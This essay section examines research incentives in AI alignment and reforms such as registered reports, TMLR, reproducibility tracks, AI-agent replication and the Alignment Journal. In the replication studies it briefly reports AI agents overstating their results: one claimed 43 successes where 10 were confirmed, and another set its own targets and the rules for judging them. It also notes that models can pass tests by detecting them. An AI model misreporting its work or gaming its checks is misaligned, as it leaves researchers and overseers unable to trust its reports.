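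None of the three reasons is a demand for novelty. If reviewers' preference for new methods kept these researchers away from conferences, some of them would presumably have mentioned it. But the list is Krueger's summary, and people who have never submitted a paper may not know what reviewers want.

### Easy problems and hard ones

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of alignment, compares most of the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth writes that researchers favour problems they can make progress on over those that could decide humanity's survival. The essay mostly assumes this and tries to explain why it happens.

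Wentworth's main explanation is selection. Two hypothetical newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice tries to work out how to get a model to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. She realises the problem is too hard and leaves for another kind of work. Bob studies debate between AI systems, gets modest results and keeps receiving grants. Departures like Alice's shift the field towards easier problems even if nobody prefers them. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easier ones, and each year 60 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second give up. After three years, about 3 people are still working on hard problems and 26 on easier ones.

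Wentworth also thinks that people flinch from the hard part of a problem. They see no way to begin, turn to an easier version, and then find a reason why it is useful. Wentworth blames this partly on recruitment through student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The essay recommends recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate and giving them a community largely separate from the current field.

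Novelty plays no part in this explanation. Bob needed something to show for his work, but it could have been a new method or a careful re-test of an old one. The problem is closer to the one Holmström and Milgrom describe, in which people put their effort into whatever others can measure. Wentworth would presumably think little of the work of the chatbot team from the introduction, because improving training data is among the most tractable kinds of alignment work.

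Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones, and the selection story doesn't show that the field has gone wrong. If nobody can yet make progress on Alice's problem, Alice was right to stop. The process does harm only if someone else could have succeeded, or if Alice would have with a few more years of funding.

### Ambition and its critics

In May 2026 Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, wrote that jobs and funding discourage ambitious work. Braun's examples included the theory of deep learning, some mechanistic interpretability, and agent foundations (the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals), but Braun didn't count small improvements to sparse autoencoders as ambitious. Ambitious proposals seldom have good short-term milestones, which makes them hard for funders to evaluate. Braun guessed that Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works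 like a brain, could earn more than ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs, because many are at companies that steer people towards currently important problems. But Shlegeris disagreed about funding and couldn't think of an ambitious direction that deserved more encouragement. Shlegeris thought LessWrong users were already too enthusiastic about novel, ambitious ideas and too ready to believe in them. Shlegeris also thought that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field, because its researchers could have done something more useful, and that its ambition had made the work worse. Shlegeris wrote that it would have been better if people had adopted the pragmatic approach sooner.

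Braun and Shlegeris disagree more about the value of the research than about the incentives, so knowing what each job pays can't settle which of them is right. If work on agent foundations is as valuable as Braun believes, a tenfold pay gap drives people away from important research, but if it is worth much less, the gap may move them to jobs where they are more useful.

Others in the discussion gave more practical explanations. One thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate many ambitious proposals, and that those people have strong opinions and projects of their own. Another thought it reasonable to hold ambitious proposals to a higher bar, because good ambitious research is harder to do. A third said that the typical AI safety researcher is probably new to the field, and perhaps to research, and shouldn't be much more ambitious yet.

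Braun also conceded that all the directions on the list get some funding. Max Nadeau, listed by Coefficient Giving as an associate program officer for technical AI safety, said he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants from the previous year for people using mathematical methods to seek stronger assurance that AI is safe. That figure covers only technical researchers who want to reduce the risk of misaligned AI and know the LessWrong literature well. Coefficient Giving had made many of the grants in the last few months and hadn't yet paid out all the money.

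That is a lot for a small area. The 2025 headcount listed only 13 people under agent foundations, theoretical safety and provably safe AI, though it put some mathematical work under other headings. By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute said its Alignment Project, which supports alignment research in general, had brought together £27 million when it announced its first 60 grants. Nadeau's figure is separate from the roughly $40 million that Open Philanthropy expected to spend over five months on an earlier call for proposals.

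Nadeau cited the $40 million as evidence that there is a limit to how strongly funders could be discouraging ambition, but said that this didn't settle the question and that the amount might not be enough. The figure is one employee's estimate from memory, and mathematical work is only one kind of ambitious research. Since all the money comes from one funder, researchers whose ideas don't appeal to its staff may still have few alternatives.

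In another comment, Nadeau judged that without one colleague who knew interpretability and theory well, the funder would have made fewer and less useful grants in those areas. Some of what looks like a bias against ambition may therefore be a shortage of people who can judge ambitious work. However, Nadeau was encouraging readers to apply for grantmaking jobs, and so had a reason to stress how much each grantmaker achieves.

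### How much academics contribute

Academic rewards matter more to alignment if academics do much of the useful work. A 2020 forum essay argued that they contribute more than insiders admit. Its author estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academics worked on AI and that a small part of their research would help with alignment, even if they had other aims. The author assumed that this research was worth 80 per cent less than work aimed directly at the problem, but still concluded that academics' total contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude as the dedicated community's.

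The conclusion depends mainly on the number of academics. To match 100 dedicated researchers, academia would need 500 people doing relevant work that is a fifth as valuable, or about 0.6 per cent of 90,000 academics. One reader thought the loss in value could be as high as 98 per cent, in which case academia would need 5,000 people, or 5.6 per cent. Shlegeris guessed in reply that the dedicated community did about 70 per cent of the valuable work.

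The author also predicted that academics would do more safety research over time. The conference record suggests that they have, but it doesn't show how useful their papers are. Linear probes are one example of academic work that was more useful than insiders realised.

### How far to trust the testimony

The most systematic collection of opinions is *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Interviewers asked about "any big mistakes the AI safety community has made in the past" or was still making. Nine people said the community relied too much on theoretical arguments, and eight said it was too insular, including two who wanted more contact with academia. Four thought too many people adopted the opinions of a few leaders.

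Rewards for novelty weren't among the main themes of the interviews, but the standard questions didn't ask about incentives. The interviewer looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds, so the numbers don't represent the whole field. Many of the experts criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a theoretical group, and no one from MIRI was available to be interviewed. Evan Hubinger defended its approach, saying that theory had been the best option before there were capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

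Most people in these debates would benefit if others accepted their diagnosis. Wentworth is a theorist who wants more people able to do theory, and Braun, who wants more ambition, counts some interpretability work as ambitious. Shlegeris runs an organisation that competes with ambitious projects for staff and money, Nadeau works for the funder under discussion, and Krueger is a professor who wants others to engage with academia. They could still be right, since people also choose their work because they believe in it, but their recommending more of what they already do is weak evidence about what the field lacks.

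Their concessions are more informative. Braun admitted that funders support ambitious work, and Shlegeris, who doesn't want more ambitious work, agreed that jobs at AI companies draw people away from it. DeepMind's interpretability team acknowledged its bias towards exciting techniques. None of the five complained that reviewers demand new components, but that may only be because most of the five don't depend on conferences.

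Researchers may also misjudge their own motives. Few people would tell an interviewer, or admit to themselves, that they added a component to impress a reviewer. Interviewers might learn more by asking about specific decisions, such as which project a researcher last abandoned, what the simplest version of their latest method was, and why they didn't publish that version. If university researchers mentioned reviewers much more often than company researchers, that would be better evidence of a novelty premium than general opinions of the field.

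## Trials and proposals for rewarding research differently

Funders and editors can change how they reward research and see whether researchers choose different projects. This test is useful because researchers may not know their own motives. Psychologists and biologists have run such trials long enough to have results. Machine learning conferences and journals are running several, and alignment has had its own journal since autumn 2026. Other designs have only been proposed.

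### Registered reports

In a registered report, researchers submit their question, method and planned analysis before they have any results. Reviewers can ask for changes. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The researchers therefore don't need a positive or surprising result to get published.

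Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. Ninety-six per cent of the ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis, against 44 per cent of the registered reports.

Complete and honest reporting could hardly produce the first figure, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with a power of 0.8 would get positive results in only 80 per cent of tests. With the same power and the usual 5 per cent false-positive rate, we would expect 44 per cent if about half of the hypotheses were true.

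Researchers were not randomly assigned to the format, and they may choose it for hypotheses they doubt. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 were replications, which researchers often attempt because they suspect the original finding is wrong. But only half of the other 30 reported support for their hypotheses, so replications explain little of the gap.

In alignment, registered reports could help most by making baseline comparisons fairer. A team could register a comparison between its new DPO variant and plain DPO, stating how many settings it will try for each. Once the plan was accepted, the team would gain nothing by neglecting the baseline. Reviewers could still reject the plan because the variant isn't new enough, so the format wouldn't reduce the premium on new methods. It is also easy to cheat when experiments are quick. A student who can test a loss function in an afternoon can run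 the experiment before registering it. Advance review makes more sense for a training run that costs tens of thousands of dollars, since a reviewer who spots a flaw in the plan can save most of that money.

### Grants that tolerate failure

Registered reports do little for someone whose idea may take five years and then fail. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, supports biologists for five years at a time and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient, and scientists whose support is not renewed get money to wind down gradually. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, mostly pays for specified projects over shorter periods, and a scientist whose project fails may struggle to renew the grant.

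Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on the NIH. They weighted the second group so that its earlier record resembled the first group's. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent, and output of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work.

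If HHMI had merely picked researchers who were about to do well, they should have failed less often. Instead, both successes and failures increased, which looks more like the result of taking risks. But HHMI also funds researchers generously, and the study can't cleanly separate the effect of its money from the effect of its patience.

This design addresses the complaint about ambition. A five-year term might have kept Wentworth's Alice working on her hard problem. It might also have funded five years of work without results, in a field where the models people study go out of date much sooner. Long grants could also help some simple methods. Sutton observed that extra computing power arrives slightly too late for a typical research project, but a longer project might still be running when it does.

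### Publishing without a novelty test

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal founded in 2022, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the paper. Reviewers aren't supposed to reject a paper for lacking novelty or likely impact. The chatbot team from the introduction could publish there, because its claims would be easy to support and anyone who runs a chatbot would be interested in the results.

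The journal also gives some papers certifications. In May 2026, TMLR (2026) listed a reproducibility certification for a paper that revisited a way of protecting people's photographs from malicious AI editing.

A paper in TMLR still gets less attention than one at a large conference. NeurIPS chose 64 TMLR papers to present in 2026, while its main track accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. If hiring committees count conference papers, a team that can get into a conference will probably write for one. Nobody seems to have compared what the same researchers send to TMLR and to conferences, so it's unclear whether they use simpler methods in their TMLR papers or submit papers there that a conference rejected.

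The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge rewards replication directly. Joelle Pineau launched it in 2018 by inviting people to pick a published paper and try to reproduce it. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explains that the field's usual standard of novelty doesn't easily reward such studies, since they propose no new architectures and set no records. The organisers therefore kept adding other rewards. They moved publication to TMLR in 2023 and held a conference at Princeton in 2025, and the challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

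Authors must first get their paper accepted by TMLR, and a committee then checks that it suits the track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes this arrangement as an experiment. Careful failures to reproduce a result are as welcome as successes. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) accepted 16 papers for presentation in Sydney on 10 December, about one for every 330 papers in the previous year's NeurIPS main track.

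Even this track gives some weight to novelty. The organisers wrote that the most insightful entries had always extended a paper's claims to new settings or discovered something further, and that they had changed the programme over the years to encourage this. A student who carefully reruns an experiment and gets the same result therefore has a reason to add something new. The addition may be useful, but plain confirmations are useful too, especially in areas where most published gains are within the margin of error.

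Two smaller changes are closer to the problems in alignment. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a 2026 challenge that encouraged participants to test published findings against random and trivial baselines. Sparse autoencoders would have benefited from such tests in 2023. According to *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026), NeurIPS has authors choose a contribution type, and reviewers judge novelty relative to that type. This makes room for negative results and infrastructure, but reviewers still judge novelty.

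### Replication by AI agents

Researchers need less reward for replicating a paper if replication takes less work. AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, are reducing that work, but their success depends heavily on what the original researchers have released.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers chose one result in advance, usually from the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the main claim, and set a tolerance and a limit on GPU time. A separate language model graded each run from its logs and files, not the agent's report. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with human graders' verdicts.

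| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 33 | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper's description | 33 | 15% |

The agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts, at a total cost of $66 per success. Failed attempts used only 29 per cent of their GPU budget on average, so lack of computing power wasn't the main obstacle. The most common mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents also misjudged their own work. One claimed 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only 10 of its runs.

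Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the best agents available in 2026 may do considerably better than those they tested. On an earlier benchmark that used only papers whose code was known to work, recent models get nearly everything right. Writing the code for a method from its description is harder, for people as well as agents. In one long-running effort, one person replicated 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. In *PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025), the best agent scored 21.0 per cent at replicating 20 ICML papers from scratch. Scale AI reports that machine learning PhDs who spent 48 hours on three of those papers scored 41.4 per cent.

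Agents do better in social science when they have the original materials. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code got 93.4 per cent of tasks right across 54 papers, and all of them right in 78.0 per cent of papers. It repaired outdated or badly organised code without help. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents had to write the analysis themselves, and just over 40 per cent of the coefficients and standard errors produced by the strongest models were exact matches.

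Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had an agent replicate four papers three times each without the original code. All 158 of its targets passed, but this perfect score needs a closer look because the agent had chosen the targets and written most of the rules for judging them. It also divided the same paper into different sets of claims on different runs.

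An agent's failure to reproduce a paper's results may be only weak evidence that the paper is unsound. Suppose 80 of 100 papers are sound, and an agent reproduces 40 per cent of the sound ones and none of the others. It fails on 48 sound papers and 20 unsound ones, so only 29 per cent of its failures involve unsound papers. If it reproduced 95 per cent of the sound papers instead, it would fail on only 4 of them, and the figure would rise to 83 per cent. Both agents can confirm results, because neither reproduces an unsound paper, but only the second is much use for refuting them.

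In the summer of 2026, a public trial showed how many people will replicate papers for a small reward. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) invited anyone to use a coding agent to replicate an ICML paper and publish a record of the attempt. The company offered free computing time and $4,000 of computing credit as prizes, including $500 for the best falsification or negative result. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, about a third of those the conference accepted.

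An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of the papers and reproduced 266 papers in full. In 23 per cent, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Confirmed problems included a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code used a different loss function from the one it described. Some authors began correcting their papers. But separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the supposed falsifications were wrong, so people still had to check them.

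Agents can also read code without rerunning everything. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent to examine 100 papers, 87 of which had released code. Only 8 papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between a paper's description and its program. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 10 per cent of them wrong or trivial.

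This kind of audit could help with Holmström and Milgrom's problem of measured and unmeasured tasks. If an agent could report that researchers tried 50 settings for their own method and only one for the baseline, careful testing would become visible and could earn credit. Researchers might respond by padding the record with pointless runs, but that would still take more work than leaving the baseline untuned.

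Alignment poses some extra difficulties. *RECLAIM* excluded papers that needed a paid or closed model, and many alignment experiments use models that only their developers can run. It also capped each experiment at 96 GPU-hours, far too few to train a *Deep Ignorance* model. The agents that replicate papers can also write new ones, and if they make another DPO variant as easy to produce as a replication, the balance between new work and replication may not change.

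### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal began by inviting selected papers and opened to all authors in autumn 2026. Its editors want to address several distortions at once and have published unusually detailed plans.

The Alignment Journal has proposed paying reviewers for their effort. One of its schemes starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week a review arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, one week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, two weeks early, would earn $1,200, plus $300 if the reviewer also wrote the public summary. The editors judged that paying about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable, because they estimated that a typical paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

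Paying reviewers gives them more incentive to read carefully, which they lack in Liu and colleagues' model of the trap between authors and reviewers. A small field can afford this, but at $3,000 a paper, it would have cost NeurIPS about $65 million for its 2025 main-track submissions.

There is little evidence so far on whether paying reviewers works. The journal's organisers first tried it for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at about $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. The organisers couldn't tell how much of the early speed came from the payments rather than the conference deadline. They also worried about favouritism and about disputes over which reviews count as excellent. Some reviewers, including most who work for governments, can't accept the money.

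Each accepted paper appears with a reviewer's summary of its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Reviewers can sign the summary to get public credit for careful reading. Readers learn more from the summary than from acceptance alone, and an author who oversells a result risks having a caveat printed beside it. But authors who can't accept the wording may withdraw the paper, so a reviewer who wants it published has a reason to soften the criticism.

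The Alignment Journal judges papers on correctness, insight and value. It doesn't always require strict novelty, and its editors will take work that synthesises known results or translates them from another field. They also want more negative results, such as impossibility theorems, refutations of published claims and attempts at a formal theory that failed for a reason the authors can explain. One of the first papers the journal listed as under review is work that a conference reviewer could easily call incremental. It takes an existing theorem, that capable general agents must contain a model of their world, and extends it to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything.

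The editors are much less welcoming to plain empirical work. They reject benchmark and dataset papers without review, along with "unprincipled training techniques evaluated primarily by performance". A submission's main claim should still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors would probably reject the chatbot team's work within days, since its whole result is that more and cleaner data improved a model's score. A benchmark such as AxBench would also be out of scope, even though it did a lot to correct the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders.

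These rules address the complaint that alignment researchers publish shallow experiments without understanding them. They do little for neglected simple methods, whose main merit is often that they work. The editors have a defensible reason, since machine learning conferences already take performance papers and overvalue short-term gains, but that doesn't help if conferences undervalue simple methods. The rules also say that a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. That judgment is a matter of taste, and an editor could easily give an exciting idea the benefit of the doubt.

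The Alignment Journal also plans to use AI in reviewing, and describes two large trials at conferences. AAAI, a general AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review without a score, for under $1 a paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine qualities, especially finding technical errors, but the AI was weak at judging novelty and significance. At ICLR in 2025, an AI agent sent reviewers private suggestions on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. Reviewers revised 27 per cent of these reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revision 89 per cent of the time.

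Cheap automated error checking would let tired reviewers judge correctness faster, so they might rely less on novelty. It could also have the opposite effect, if reviewers leave correctness to the software and spend all their time on whether a paper is exciting.

### Public grants and focused organisations

Journals can reward only work that somebody has already paid for. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and some computing power, for work on problems in the institute's public agenda. Its first 60 grants would average £450,000 if they used all of its £27 million. Researchers can win a grant by making progress on a listed problem, without first having to persuade reviewers that the problem is new or important.

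The money could also ease the shortage of computing power that kept universities from testing data filters. An average grant would pay to train several models of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of the projects are too recent to judge, and the grants were not assigned by lottery, so even good results would not show what the recipients would have done without the money.

A focused research organisation is a temporary non-profit that hires a full-time team to build one tool, dataset or other public good. Budgets are typically tens of millions of dollars over about five years. Convergent Research, which helps set up such organisations, has supported teams that map brain tissue and a team that has developed the proof checker Lean since 2023. The staff earn salaries for meeting engineering goals, so they can spend a year cleaning data or maintaining software without needing to produce a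 paper from it.

This design suits simple methods that need a lot of dull work. A third of a $30 million budget would train more than 200 models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, enough to study filtering across many subjects and model sizes. The evidence for the design is a set of individual successes, with no comparison group. A founder who picks the wrong goal also commits far more money to it than a professor who picks the wrong project. For example, a team given five years of funding in 2023 might well have set out to build a complete catalogue of a model's features with sparse autoencoders.

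### Designs that nobody has tried

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed that machine learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques. Conferences can't force authors to withdraw a flawed paper and offer no official way to attach a correction. Critics who post elsewhere get little attention. A published critique of one well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2 per cent as many citations as the original. One researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a badly tuned baseline, but reported the mistake only on Twitter because they thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

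One example from Schaeffer and colleagues comes from preference training. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. An OpenAI paper gave a formula for how far this moves the model's behaviour from the original, and later studies of reward models used it. The formula gives only an upper limit. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, nobody had checked whether the correct value would change the later results.

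The proposed track for critiques would give critics the same peer review and prestige as other authors, and would include the criticized authors in the review. It would also cover papers with reproducible results but misleading interpretations. Its proponents acknowledge that their case rests partly on anecdotes. The track would also create its own bias. A researcher who spent three months checking a famous paper and found it correct would have no refutation to submit, so critics would have a reason to keep looking until they found a fault.

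*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) proposes a way to reward researchers for confirming published results. Independent researchers would send a journal a report on a paper it had already published. If the report passed peer review, the paper would carry a badge, with different badges for rerunning the original code and for rebuilding the method without it. Students could list the work on their CVs.

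Each paper could have at most two badges. This limit would encourage people to verify a wider range of papers, but it might also start a race to verify the famous ones. Partial attempts wouldn't qualify, so a team that came close to matching a result would have little to show for its time. The evidence on existing badges is modestly encouraging. López-Moreno and colleagues cite a study in which papers with reviewer-evaluated materials generally got no extra visibility, although one type of badge was associated with materials staying available for longer.

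A more radical plan comes from software engineering, where some researchers complain that reviewers care only about novelty and others complain that reviewers demand too much rigour. Massacci and Mbaka (2026) propose splitting each conference paper in two in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*. Researchers would first publish a new idea with a detailed plan for testing it. From the next year, anyone, including the original researchers, could carry out the plan and publish the results.

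This would address both criticisms. People with ambitious ideas would get credit before they could prove them, and the people who tested an idea would often have no stake in its success. But the proposers could lose the credit for the result to a faster team, and testers would probably concentrate on the most exciting plans. A year's delay is also a long time in alignment. Massacci and Mbaka base their argument on survey comments, which show that the frustration exists but not that their remedy would work.

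Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, proposes changing the standards reviewers apply. Diaz-Rodriguez argues that reviewers often treat large models, elaborate training and difficult theory as signs of depth, which creates a "complexity premium". Under the proposal, authors would instead state an idea, say what observable pattern it predicts in a modern model, and design an experiment to look for that pattern. For example, if training on blends of two images makes a classifier behave smoothly between them, its scores should change roughly in a straight line as one image fades into the other. A small laboratory can test this without setting a benchmark record.

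A reviewer who followed this advice would be kinder to simple methods and to researchers with little money. But Diaz-Rodriguez does not measure the complexity premium, and small experiments can mislead, as they did for SimPO in Li's comparison of DPO variants. A simple, scalable method may also have no striking idea behind it. The chatbot team could predict only that cleaner data would help, and a reviewer looking for ideas might find that as dull as a reviewer looking for novelty would.

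### Which design addresses which distortion

For the chatbot team, the most useful designs are TMLR, which would publish the work, and a focused organisation, which would pay for it. Most of the others reward checking, understanding or risk-taking. A more direct reward would be an ongoing contest in which anyone could enter a method, old or new, and independent testers would tune every entry equally. RobustBench did part of this for adversarial examples, and plain adversarial training performed best. An alignment version would first need a measure of good behaviour that models can't satisfy just by detecting the test.

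| Design | Status | What it rewards | Distortion it targets | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered reports | Tested in psychology | A sound plan, whatever the result | Preference for positive and surprising findings | Delay; easy to cheat when experiments are quick |
| Long grants that tolerate failure | Tested in biology | Risky work by promising people | Retreat from ambitious projects | More failures, which the funder discovers late |
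| TMLR | Running | Claims that the evidence supports | Rejection of useful work for lacking novelty | Less prestige than a major conference |
| NeurIPS reproducibility track | First held in 2026 | Careful replication | Lack of credit for checking | Very small; still favours added insights |
| Replication and audits by AI agents | Running | Little in itself, but makes checking cheap | Weak baselines and hidden errors | Agents' failures are hard to interpret |
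| Alignment Journal | Open since autumn 2026 | Understanding, negative results and careful reviews | Shallow experiments and hurried reviewing | Excludes benchmarks and most performance papers |
| Alignment Project | Running | Progress on listed problems | Lack of money and computing power outside companies | Results not yet clear |
| Focused research organisations | Running in other fields | Tools, data and engineering | Neglect of useful work that yields few papers | Large bets on one goal |
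| Refutations track | Proposed | Finding errors | Mistakes that go uncorrected | No credit for finding that a paper is right |
| Verification badges | Proposed | Confirming published results | Lack of credit for replication | Little credit for partial or failed attempts |
| Separate papers for plans and results | Proposed | New ideas and independent tests, separately | Both the novelty premium and excessive caution | At least a year's delay |
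| Judging ideas by their predictions | Proposed | Clear explanations with small, sharp tests | Preference for complexity and scale | May miss methods that work only at scale |
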